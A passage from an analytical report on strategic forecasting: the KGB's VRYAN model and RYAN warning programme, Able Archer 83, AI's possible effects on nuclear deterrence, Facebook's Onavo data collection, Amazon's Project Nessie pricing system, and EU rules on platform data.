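| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report mentions a Soviet "preemptive attack within a few weeks" of the score falling that low. A preemptive attack is one a country makes because it expects to be attacked soon. Censors removed the beginning of the sentence, so readers cannot tell who made this claim or whether the Board believed it. The Board found no link between VRYAN and Soviet military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared for such a score.

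*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, gives a similar account. In early 1981, the KGB used a computer program to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Fischer regards this as a long-run forecast, but the Politburo reacted as if the danger were close.

### VRYAN and RYAN

In May 1981, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, addressed a closed meeting of KGB officers. Andropov told them that their main task was to detect American preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The V in VRYAN stands for the Russian word for "surprise". People used the two names loosely, and the Board calls both the model and the programme VRYAN. For clarity, this report uses VRYAN for the computer model and RYAN for the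 wider collection of warning signs by agents.

VRYAN estimated whether the United States was strong enough to be tempted to attack, while RYAN looked for evidence that it was preparing an attack. In principle RYAN was the more sensible project, because a government that has decided on war has to prepare for it, and spies may notice the preparations.

Much of the evidence about RYAN comes from the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which helped the KGB with it. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a KGB catalogue of 292 warning signs. Agents were to watch the White House car park, for example, and check how the US National Archives was treating the most important government documents. They also had instructions to monitor blood banks, the heads of churches, and the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

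Some of the signs were better chosen. The KGB had identified two aircraft from which the president could command a nuclear war, and it told agents to watch missile depots. But Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had ranked the 292 signs or given them numerical weights, and they could not find out how many would have been enough to predict an attack. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they were covering 226 of the signs, "albeit in varying degrees", but did not make clear whether the results pointed to war or peace.

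### What was wrong with the method

VRYAN's designers assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger, so they used strength as a stand-in for intent. This is a poor assumption, because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. It also meant that a bad Soviet harvest or a shortage of foreign currency could lower the score and make an American attack look more likely, even if American intentions had not changed.

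The score may have been a fair measure of what it was meant to measure, since the Soviet economy was falling behind and the country broke up in 1991. But a reading of 45 is not a probability and doesn't refer to a particular event or date, so no outcome could clearly prove it wrong. Nobody could have calculated a Brier score for VRYAN or checked its calibration.

The weights were also a problem, because the KGB's specialists reportedly chose factors that they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Factories and manpower were essential to the Soviet victory in that war, which took four years. A nuclear war might be over in hours, and its outcome would depend heavily on how many weapons survived the first attack and hardly at all on the size of the workforce.

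American analysts later ran simulations that roughly imitated VRYAN. From these, the Board inferred that the model would have shown that, if the Americans struck first, Soviet forces would deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. That shortfall would have alarmed a Soviet planner. But an American president considering a first strike would still have had to expect about 1,500 warheads in return, enough to destroy every large American city.

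A different problem for RYAN's collectors was that headquarters had told them what to find. In March 1984, the KGB's London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The office had taken the story from a British newspaper. Moscow praised the office for reporting a local campaign for blood donors, since blood drives were on the list of warning signs. By then most of the London officers doubted the whole effort, but they sent in whatever they could find.

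From February 1983, the KGB required reports every two weeks, even when there was nothing new. This was a good rule because an absence of preparations is evidence of peace. But headquarters rewarded alarming reports, which often arrived without context or a named source. According to the Board, the leaders' anxiety led to more reports, which made them more anxious. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this a vicious circle.

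Some signs also reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle en masse. The United States kept a third of its strategic nuclear forces on permanent alert and could have attacked without such preparations. Even good agents could not fully correct such mistakes. The KGB and the Stasi had well-placed sources inside NATO, the Western military alliance, and knew that its crisis procedures were designed to give warning of a Soviet attack, but they decided that NATO could use the same procedures to launch its own attack.

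The Americans sometimes made the data worse. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, cites an official American history that describes the navy's operations near the Soviet Union as "calculated to induce paranoia". The FBI noted that American agencies had given double agents material that could suggest plans for a first strike. The agencies presumably did this to deceive or impress the KGB, but it was risky when the KGB was looking for signs of such a strike.

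### Why an alarm would probably be false

Even a much better warning system would have struggled, because nuclear attacks are so rare. An invented example shows why. Suppose the chance of an American attack in a given month is 1 in 1,000. A warning system raises the alarm in 95% of the months when an attack is coming, and in 5% of the months when none is. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an attack after an alarm is

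P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.9%

In 100,000 such months there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 95 of them. It would also raise 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 peaceful months. An attack is about nineteen times more likely after an alarm, which is a good reason to look more closely, but 98% of alarms would be false.

Suppose three agents in three capitals each raise such an alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of an attack rises from 1.9% after the first to 27% after the second and 87% after the third. But if all three are reporting the same NATO exercise because Moscow told them to look for it, the chance stays close to 1.9%, because their reports, like Hamas's reassuring signals, should not be counted separately.

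How much this matters depends on what the government might do. In another invented example, a country loses 100 if it is struck first, 60 if it strikes first, because some of the enemy's weapons survive and hit back, and nothing if there is peace. If its leaders believe the chance of an attack is p, they expect to lose 100p by waiting and 60 by striking, so striking first looks better once p is above 60%.

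After one alarm, the expected loss is 1.9 from waiting and 60 from striking, so the leaders should wait. If they get three alarms and wrongly treat them as independent, they put the expected loss from waiting at 87, and this error would lead them to start a nuclear war.

This calculation is crude because it leaves out the people the first strike would kill in the other country and assumes that nothing else, such as a telephone call, can prevent the attack. But it shows why the believed chance of an attack can be as dangerous as the real one. If each side knows that the other may strike out of fear, each has more reason to be afraid. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

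A country can make its rival less tempted to strike first by making its own weapons harder to destroy. If enough of them would survive to raise the rival's loss from striking first to 95, the rival's threshold rises from 60% to 95%. The Soviet Union did move in this direction. The Board expected 75% of the Soviet strategic force to be on mobile systems likely to survive an attack by the late 1990s, compared with 25% in 1979. The Soviet Union also cut the time that submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles from hours to as little as 20 minutes. This made the submarines less vulnerable, but commanders of a force that can launch quickly may also have less time to discover that an alarm is false.

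### Did the Politburo believe it?

The Board could not establish how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo. It suspected that the model had some influence, because almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers and might trust a number that looked scientific. Soviet military doctrine also held that whoever launched a mass nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage. In Soviet exercises, the war in Europe usually turned nuclear when Soviet forces preempted a NATO strike.

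Soviet leaders' statements were less alarming in private than in public. In 1981, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way. "Maybe I am wrong," he added. In May 1983, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo he doubted the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without good reason. He also said their allies would oppose a first strike.

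The timing also suggests that VRYAN had limited influence. Soviet power did not recover much after 1984, so the score presumably stayed low. Yet the Board reports that by early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. When the acting head of the London office raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow, he was sworn at. The attack that the KGB had expected for years had not come, and some of the most suspicious leaders had died or lost their jobs. These changes seem to have mattered more than VRYAN's score.

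RYAN itself continued after the fear had passed. In mid-1984, the KGB created a new division for it with 300 posts, and the monthly RYAN reports published by Schaefer and colleagues run until April 1989. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, later said that RYAN amounted to regular assurances that nobody was planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

Even the model's location is uncertain. Gordievsky described a large computer model of the balance of forces, with numbers and relative weights, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. The Stasi files mention a rather primitive Soviet system and software trouble. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, warned that Soviet plans for computers sometimes came to nothing. The model probably existed in some form but may have been less impressive than the Board's sources suggested.

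### The Able Archer exercise

On 7 November 1983, NATO began Able Archer 83, a five-day exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise used new procedures and, unlike earlier versions, took imaginary forces through each stage from normal readiness to general alert. According to *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021), the imaginary war started in Yemen and drew in the superpowers through Syria and Iran, and Soviet forces then overran Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

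KGB headquarters had warned its officers that February that an attack would probably come under cover of an exercise. A real exercise and a disguised attack would look much the same from outside, so Able Archer was weak evidence of an attack, particularly as NATO held such an exercise every year.

The Soviet military reacted more strongly than it had to earlier exercises. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports more than 36 intelligence flights. Some units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the forces that would use them, and kept aircraft ready to take off within 30 minutes, day and night. Apart from intelligence missions, flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. The alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

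The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it found it hard to judge how deep the worry went. It thought some forces were preparing to preempt a NATO attack or to hit back after one. But American intelligence had seen no sign of the large-scale mobilisation it would expect to see before any Soviet attack on NATO.

Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, thinks the danger is largely a myth. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that Soviet and allied observers watched the exercise calmly. The Stasi files support the first point. A report dated 7 November, the day Able Archer began, records a senior KGB officer saying that no central decisions about RYAN had yet been made. The new division, with its 300 posts, was created eight months later.

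Still, RYAN could produce alarming reports even while incomplete. The London office already had orders to report every two weeks, though it often failed to. During the exercise, Moscow sent its offices in Western Europe an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. The Soviet air force could also have gone on alert without help from the KGB.

The National Security Archive takes the war scare more seriously than Miles does, but it agrees that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. It quotes the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, who wrote eight days after the exercise that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for war. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces at the time, remembered going on combat alert. He said they knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike. Andrian Danilevich, a senior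 strategist, recalled frightening moments in 1983 but no immediate threat. He thought the KGB had exaggerated because it did not understand military affairs.

Soviet officers had reasons to play down their fear after the Cold War, and Ustinov may have wanted to stir up opposition to new American missiles in Europe. But the evidence as a whole suggests that parts of the Soviet military were nervous and took real precautions, not that the Politburo was close to ordering an attack. Those precautions could still have been dangerous if something else had gone wrong that week, such as an accident or a faulty radar warning.

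The American officers in charge of the exercise knew that some Soviet forces were on unusual alert and did not respond. The Board thinks this was the right decision, though the officers made it on instinct. If they had put their own forces on alert, RYAN's collectors would have had a real warning sign to report.

American analysts were also too confident. In 1984 they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of war, although they knew very little about how those leaders made decisions. The Board recommended that analysts in such cases set out several explanations and estimate how likely each one was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Analysts who thought the Soviet fear was probably propaganda could still have advised the president to avoid provocative exercises, because being wrong could have done so much harm.

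### A modern version

Some people now want AI to help with decisions of this kind. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical model that predicts how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan Island with conventional weapons. In the example, the model gives a 68% chance that China launches large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it does nothing, a 10% chance that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon, and a 2% chance that it uses one against Hawaii.

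This forecast improves on VRYAN's score by assigning probabilities to stated events. But nobody could check whether the 2% was well calibrated without a long record of similar strikes on nuclear powers, and none exists. An error that looks small could also be decisive. If the true chance of a nuclear attack on Hawaii were 6%, the forecast would be off by only four percentage points, but the president would have underestimated the risk threefold. Training the model on simulated crises would not solve this, since language models playing out such crises often failed to predict one another's escalation.

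### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

AI might also change the balance that VRYAN was meant to measure. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security analyst Nikita Lalwani lists three ways an attacker could undermine it: destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

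To destroy all the weapons, the attacker would first have to find them, including those on submerged submarines and lorry-mounted launchers. That task suits a system that combines satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals from across the world. If such a system worked well enough, it could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026, also published in AI Frontiers) argues that this is a serious risk if one country gets far ahead in AI. It says that disarming a nuclear rival has always been physically possible but far too expensive. For example, a defender might need a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile. If AI made tracking and interception much cheaper, nuclear powers could lose the protection that high costs have given them.

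There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible. Seawater blocks radio waves and light, so navies find submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can pick out a faint signal from noise, but it cannot analyse a sound that no sensor recorded. A rival can also build decoys, move its launchers more often or learn what fools the software. Decoys can be cheap, which would give the hiding side a cost advantage.

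The attacker also needs almost perfect results. Suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 50 only about 8% of the time. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99% increases that to only 61%. If the country had 12 launchers, an attacker with a 95% chance against each would destroy them all 54% of the time, so small nuclear arsenals are probably more vulnerable to such an attack than large ones. No attacker could rehearse the whole operation, so a government would have to rely on an untested estimate of these chances.

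But deterrence can weaken before a disarming strike becomes possible. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that systems that reliably locate submerged missile submarines could make a country less confident that it could retaliate. Its government might then build more weapons, put its forces on higher alert or plan to launch as soon as it received a warning. It would then depend more on warning systems whose alarms are usually false.

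AI could also make deterrence safer. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, list more reliable warning and more resilient deterrence among the opportunities of commercial technology. They also list new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces among its risks. In the first invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1.9% to about 49%. That would be a great improvement, although about half of the alarms would still be false.

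## Facebook's Onavo and Amazon's Project Nessie

A large internet company can sometimes observe its rivals more closely than an intelligence service can observe a foreign government. The rivals' customers may use its apps, the rivals may sell through its shop, and their prices are on public websites. Facebook and Amazon have both been accused of using such information against competitors. Facebook owned Onavo Protect, a free privacy app that recorded how people used other companies' apps. Amazon ran a pricing system called Project Nessie. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleges that Nessie predicted when other shops would copy a price rise.

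### What Onavo could see

Facebook bought the Israeli company Onavo in October 2013. Onavo Protect was a virtual private network (VPN), a service that sends a phone's internet traffic through the operator's servers. People often install a VPN for privacy, since it hides their traffic from others, such as the owner of a café's wi-fi, but the VPN's operator can observe that traffic.

For Facebook, it worked roughly as follows:

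1. A user installed the app and switched on the VPN, and the phone began sending its traffic through Onavo's servers.
2. Onavo recorded which websites the user visited, which apps were on the phone, how often the user opened them and how long each visit lasted.
3. Onavo and Facebook's Israeli subsidiary passed the data to Facebook, which could use an algorithm to link a person's records to his or her Facebook account.
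4. Facebook used anonymous totals from many users to improve its products, plan its marketing and develop its commercial strategy.

This description comes from the judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (Abraham, 2023), which relied on facts that both sides had agreed. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021.) The company's internal documents called the app "a business intelligence tool" and described its users as a sample about whom Facebook could know "nearly everything they are doing on their mobile device".

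People who install a free VPN are not typical phone users, so Facebook's figures for any one app may have been far from the true ones. Growth is easier to measure. Suppose 10% of the sample use a new messaging app when only 5% of the public do, and a year later the figures are 20% and 10%. The sample overstates the app's use by a factor of two both times, but it correctly shows that use has doubled. The growth estimate is reliable as long as the bias stays the same.

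A rival would also have found it hard to mislead Facebook. The baker in the earlier example could hide his plans by ordering flour he didn't need, but an app company cannot easily hide its growth from someone watching its customers' phones.

### WhatsApp and Snapchat

In December 2018, a committee of the UK Parliament published 250 pages of internal emails between Facebook and other companies, CircleID (2018) reported. The committee had obtained them from the head of Six4Three, a software company that was suing Facebook, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook responds to the publishing of confidential emails by UK lawmakers* (2018). The emails included confidential charts of Onavo's figures, one of which showed people sending more than twice as many messages a day on WhatsApp as on Facebook's mobile service. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014, four months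 after it bought Onavo.

The committee's chairman, Damian Collins, said Onavo's data had helped Facebook decide "which companies to acquire, and which to treat as a threat". Facebook replied that Six4Three had cherry-picked the documents, according to bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove*.

The Onavo charts are good evidence that Facebook was watching WhatsApp closely, but weaker evidence that it would have acted differently without them. WhatsApp had announced in December 2013 that it had 400 million monthly users, so anyone could see that it was a serious competitor. Onavo's data could also show how heavily people used WhatsApp and how that compared with Facebook's own service. This may have made Facebook quicker to buy WhatsApp or willing to pay more for it, but the published papers are not enough to tell.

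Facebook also reportedly tried to buy Snapchat in 2013, but Snapchat refused. In August 2016, Instagram, which Facebook had owned since 2012, introduced a close copy of Snapchat's Stories, posts that disappear after 24 hours. The Wall Street Journal reported a year later that Facebook had seen in Onavo's data that Snapchat's growth was slowing, months before Snapchat's parent company disclosed it. Facebook could therefore check early whether its copy was working, while governments seldom learn so quickly how their actions have affected a rival.

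Onavo's VPN could show that somebody was using Snapchat but not what they were doing in it, because Snapchat encrypted its traffic. In March 2024, a California court unsealed papers from an advertisers' lawsuit against Meta. According to these papers, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained in June 2016 that encryption left the company without good figures on Snapchat, and asked his staff to find a way around it.

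Onavo's engineers proposed software that would let Facebook's servers pose as Snapchat's. A phone with the software installed would send its Snapchat traffic to Facebook, which would decrypt it, record what the user was doing, and forward the traffic to Snapchat. Staff named the work Project Ghostbusters, apparently after the ghost in Snapchat's logo. The advertisers' lawyers alleged that Facebook later also used the method on YouTube and Amazon.

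Meta answered that a witness for Snapchat's parent company could not identify any advertising sale lost because of this research. That is a fair point about the advertisers' claim for damages, but not a strong one about competition. If Facebook used what it learned to improve Instagram, Snapchat would have lost users gradually, and nobody could have traced any particular lost sale to Onavo. The court unsealed the papers without endorsing either side's account.

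Facebook lost this view of its rivals because of Apple's rules on data collection. In August 2018, Apple made Facebook withdraw Onavo Protect from the iPhone's app store, and Facebook closed the app the following year.

### A penalty for misleading users

The Australian case concerned what Onavo told its users. Between February 2016 and October 2017, the app's listings in the Apple and Google stores promised to keep people's data safe but did not make clear that the company would use it for other purposes. A ten-page privacy policy described those uses, and users could reach it through links on Onavo's website or when they first opened the app. Abraham ordered Onavo and Facebook's Israeli subsidiary to pay A$10 million each.

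Australians had installed the app 271,220 times, so the penalty came to about A$74 per installation. The theoretical maximum penalty was more than A$145 billion, which the judge considered too large to be a useful guide. Both sides agreed that the listings were not deliberately misleading, and the judge dismissed the claim against Meta itself.

Because the companies admitted the facts, this is the firmest public evidence of what Onavo collected. But it covers a period that began two years after Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, so it can't show what influenced that purchase. The companies broke the law by misleading consumers, not by studying competitors. In the statement AdNews printed, Meta said the penalty was about "disclosures". If the listings had prominently explained what Facebook would do with the data, Facebook could probably have used the results against Snapchat without breaking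 this law.

### The FTC's case against Meta

In December 2020, the FTC sued Facebook, alleging that it was illegally keeping a monopoly in "personal social networking" (roughly, apps for sharing with friends). The FTC argued that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 because it saw them as threats. The FTC had allowed both purchases at the time.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, because the law the agency relied on lets it seek an order only against a present or imminent violation. The FTC's market included Snapchat and a small app, MeWe, but not TikTok or YouTube. Boasberg added both, since friends' posts now take up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Meta's share of time spent in this wider market was about 30%. Without YouTube it was 54% by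 the FTC expert's figures, still well below the level at which American courts usually find a monopoly.

Boasberg did not decide whether Facebook had bought its rivals to remove them. He allowed that the FTC's narrower market might have existed when Facebook bought them. He left WhatsApp out of his analysis because neither side placed it in the market. The ruling therefore does not clear or condemn Facebook's use of Onavo.

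Data on how people use rival apps helped Meta win the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against it. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes how nearly 50,000 people let Meta record the time they spent in every app on their phones over 18 weeks. When they spent less time on Facebook or Instagram, they tended to spend more on YouTube and TikTok. Meta's expert, John List, also ran an experiment with 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their Facebook or Instagram use. The people he paid also switched to YouTube and TikTok, among other apps, and Judge Boasberg considered this the best single piece of evidence.

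YouTube, like Meta, has tracked people's use of a rival's app. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, YouTube identified people who had tried to open TikTok and checked which app they opened in the next five minutes.

The evidence in the case also shows that such data may do little to preserve a lead. By 2019, Meta estimated that TikTok accounted for almost a quarter of the year-on-year fall in the time people spent on Instagram. Meta had seen the threat early, but it still had to build something people liked as much. It responded with Reels, short videos much like TikTok's, which probably won back some of that time. Yet experts' estimates of Meta's share of a market that includes TikTok but not YouTube fell from 58% in 2022 to 54% in 2025. The two estimates come from different experts, so the fall is uncertain, but Meta did not regain the position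 it had held before TikTok arrived.

The FTC appealed in January 2026. A senior official told reporters that judging only Meta's present position was "a fundamental error", while Meta called the decision correct, according to Gulf News' *Monopoly case*. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia backed the FTC in the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Texas et al. as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

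### How Project Nessie worked

Onavo measured what rivals' customers were doing. Nessie, on the FTC's account, forecast what the rivals themselves would do. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, and the court released most of the passages about Nessie that November. According to the complaint and press reports, the system worked in four steps:

1. Amazon ran tests, beginning in 2010, to find out which online shops tracked its prices (Insurance Journal (2023)).
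2. The algorithm picked out products for which it predicted that other shops would follow a price rise.
3. It raised Amazon's prices for those products.
4. If the other shops followed, Amazon kept the higher price. If a competitor such as Target did not, the price went back down, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TechSpot summarises.

This is a conditional forecast, and AI systems have done worse on such forecasts than on ordinary questions. Amazon had an unusually good way to learn the answer because it could raise a price, watch what happened, and repeat this with other products.

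The rivals were also easy to predict. Many online shops use software that automatically matches Amazon's price, so Amazon had no hidden plan to uncover. A shop also doesn't necessarily lose when Amazon predicts its response correctly. Unlike the players in matching pennies, two shops may both earn more if they both raise their prices, because their customers pay more.

The FTC alleges that Nessie made Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit, and that Amazon judged the project "an incredible success", as GeekWire quotes from the complaint. Entrepreneur reports that the FTC also alleges Amazon switched Nessie off when outsiders were watching closely and back on later. If so, Amazon was hiding the system mainly from regulators and the public, since competitors' software would have followed the price whether or not the competitors knew about Nessie.

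### When a price rise pays

An invented example shows what the forecast could be worth. A shop sells 1,000 units of a product a month at a profit of 5 each, or 5,000 in total. It considers raising the price by 1.

- If its rival follows, the shop still sells 1,000 units and now makes 6 on each. Its profit is 6,000, a gain of 1,000.
- If the rival does not follow, some customers leave and sales fall to 700. The profit is 700 × 6 = 4,200, a loss of 800.

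If the chance that the rival follows is p, the average change in profit is

1,000p − 800(1 − p) = 1,800p − 800

The average gain is above zero when p, the chance that rivals follow, is more than 800/1,800, or about 44%. Suppose rivals follow price rises on 40% of all products. A shop that raised prices at random would lose an average of 80 per product. But if it could pick out products on which rivals follow 80% of the time, it would gain an average of 640 per product.

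The forecast is wrong for one product in five, but the shop can tolerate this because it can spread the mistakes over thousands of products.

It can also undo them. If it lowers the price again after a week whenever the rival does not follow, the loss falls from 800 to 200, taking a month as four weeks, and a price rise is profitable on average whenever the chance of being followed is above 17%. Raising prices at random now gains an average of 280 a product, and using the forecast to choose products on which the rival follows 80% of the time gains 760. The forecast still helps, but it adds 480 a product instead of the earlier 720, because trial and error can partly replace prediction when a company can reverse a decision at little cost.

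Quick reversals also affect the rival's choice. Suppose the rival also sells 1,000 units a month at a profit of 5 each, and gains the 300 customers who leave the first shop. If it keeps its old price all month, it makes 1,300 × 5 = 6,500, more than the 6,000 it would make by matching the increase. But if the first shop gives up after a week, the rival keeps the extra customers for only that week and makes 5,375 over the month, less than it would by matching. A rival that learns this from experience becomes easier to predict, unlike an opponent in matching pennies. When both shops charge the higher price, their customers together pay 2,000 more a month.

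The real numbers are not public, and the invented ones leave out a lot, including customers buying less when every shop charges more. But they suggest a reason for the FTC to object to Nessie even though Amazon and its rivals never agreed on a price. Fixing prices with a competitor is illegal, but predicting that a competitor will match a price increase involves no agreement, so the FTC relies on a broader ban on "unfair methods of competition".

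### Amazon's answer

Amazon says the FTC has grossly mischaracterised Nessie. According to its spokesman, Tim Doyle, the company used it to stop price matching from producing prices "so low that they were unsustainable". Courthouse News reports that it ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended, and ended several years ago. TechSpot, following the Wall Street Journal, reports that it ended in 2019.

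The problem Amazon describes can happen. Suppose one shop cuts a price by mistake and a second automatically matches it. The first corrects its mistake, but its software then matches the second shop's low price. Neither shop will raise its price until the other does. A system that predicts whether the other shop would follow an increase could get prices back up.

Amazon's account is persuasive if Nessie only returned prices to where they had been before such an accident, and the FTC's is persuasive if Nessie regularly pushed them higher. Amazon's records of prices over time should show which happened, though a court would still have to estimate what prices would have been without Nessie. Amazon's claim that the system failed is hard to reconcile with the words "incredible success", unless the project made money without solving the problem it was meant to solve.

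The FTC calls the $1 billion excess profit, as Fortune (2023) also reports, but TechSpot cites an unnamed person who called it revenue. Both terms may describe the same money, because if sales stay the same, almost all the extra revenue from a higher price is profit.

No court has yet decided who is right. In 2024, Judge John Chun in Seattle refused to dismiss the FTC's claims, which meant only that the alleged conduct would be illegal if the FTC could prove it. He later scheduled the trial for February 2027. Nessie is one part of a larger case about how Amazon treats sellers and discourages discounts, so Amazon could win on Nessie and lose on the rest, or the reverse.

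### European limits on a platform's data

The FTC is challenging Amazon's use of a forecast, while European regulators have tried to restrict the data that a platform may use.

Amazon sells goods on its own marketplace alongside independent sellers. It can see how many units each seller ships, how much each seller earns and how many people look at each product. In 2020, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, formally objected that Amazon was using these figures in its own retail business. Amazon could let other sellers take the risk of trying new products, then stock the ones that succeeded.

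Amazon disputed this but offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding in December 2022 without finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use non-public data about independent sellers' activities in its competing retail business. The promise covers Amazon's software as well as its staff, and an independent trustee monitors compliance. If Amazon breaks the commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover without first proving that it broke competition law. The data commitment lasts five years, until late 2027.

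The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has no such end date. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that run a very large platform between businesses and consumers. As a rule, a gatekeeper has at least €7.5 billion in annual European turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Amazon and Meta have had to comply since March 2024. Two of the DMA's rules concern data directly:

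- **Article 5(2)** forbids a gatekeeper to combine personal data from its main platform services with personal data from its other services, or to use the data from one in another, unless the user has had a real choice and agreed.
- **Article 6(2)** forbids a gatekeeper to compete with its business users by using non-public data that they or their customers generate on its platform.

Article 6(2) turns the main point of Amazon's promise into a general rule. It covers data that business users supply and data that a gatekeeper derives from their activity, such as their customers' clicks and searches. The rule would matter to any company that both serves and competes with other firms, which now includes AI developers, if the Commission designated that company a gatekeeper for such a service.

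### What the rules would have stopped

Neither Facebook's nor Amazon's conduct fits these rules neatly. The table shows how each rule would apply to four practices on a plain reading, though a court might interpret the rules differently.

| Practice | Amazon's commitments | Article 5(2) | Article 6(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon uses marketplace sellers' private sales figures to choose its own stock | Ban it until late 2027 | Mostly irrelevant | Bans it |
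| Amazon predicts from public prices which shops will follow a price rise | Do not reach it | Does not reach it | Does not reach it |
| Facebook links VPN records to people's Facebook accounts | Irrelevant | Bans it without consent | Probably does not reach it |
| Facebook counts Snapchat's users from anonymous VPN totals | Irrelevant | Probably does not reach it | Probably does not reach it |

None of the three applies to Nessie, because competing shops' prices are public. If Amazon had also used private figures from its marketplace sellers, the commitments and Article 6(2) would apply to those figures, but Amazon could remove them and keep the rest of the system. Banning the use of public prices would be a poor solution because shops also need them to undercut each other. Only a rule about the price rises themselves, like the one the FTC is relying on, could cover Nessie as the FTC describes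 it.

Article 6(2) mostly doesn't cover Onavo, for a different reason. The DMA's list of covered platforms includes social networks, app stores, operating systems and browsers, but not VPNs. Snapchat was also not Onavo's business customer. Its users just had Onavo on their phones. Article 5(2) would give those users a say over whether their Onavo data was linked to their Facebook accounts, but Snapchat could not object if they all agreed. Facebook also didn't need to know who the users were to see that Snapchat was growing.

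The result might be different for a company that controls the phone's operating system. An app maker is a business user of the operating system and its app store, so Article 6(2) should stop their owner from using private data about a competing app. For example, if Google had learned through Android which apps people opened when TikTok went down, its YouTube service could not lawfully use that data against TikTok in Europe.

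The DMA also requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned purchases of other digital companies, including small ones that would otherwise escape notice. This might draw attention to a purchase like Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp, but the Commission would still need its ordinary merger powers to block the deal.

Enforcement has so far focused on consent. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2). Meta had asked Facebook and Instagram users to choose between letting it combine their data for personalised advertising and paying for an ad-free version. The Commission held that Meta should also have offered an equivalent service that used less personal data, as Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* explains. The fine was about $234 million, or roughly 0.14% of Meta's 2024 revenue, and the maximum is 10%. Like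 the Australian penalty, it concerned Meta's treatment of its users.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any company under Article 6(2). Gatekeepers may be complying, or breaches may be hard to find. A seller who sees Amazon launch a similar product can't tell whether Amazon used the seller's private sales figures, read the public reviews or had the same idea. To find out, an investigator would have to trace which data went into Amazon's software. If a model had learned from millions of records, even Amazon's engineers might struggle to say how much one seller's figures had influenced it.

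## AI developers as holders of data and forecasting systems

No other kind of company comes closer than an AI developer to owning a central forecasting system. The largest developers serve a billion people or more, and some have models that forecast about as well as superforecasters. AI developers also receive the text their users write. Programmers paste unreleased code into Claude or ChatGPT, lawyers upload contracts, and managers ask for help with plans they have not announced. Facebook's Onavo app, by comparison, could show that people were using Snapchat but not what they wrote there.

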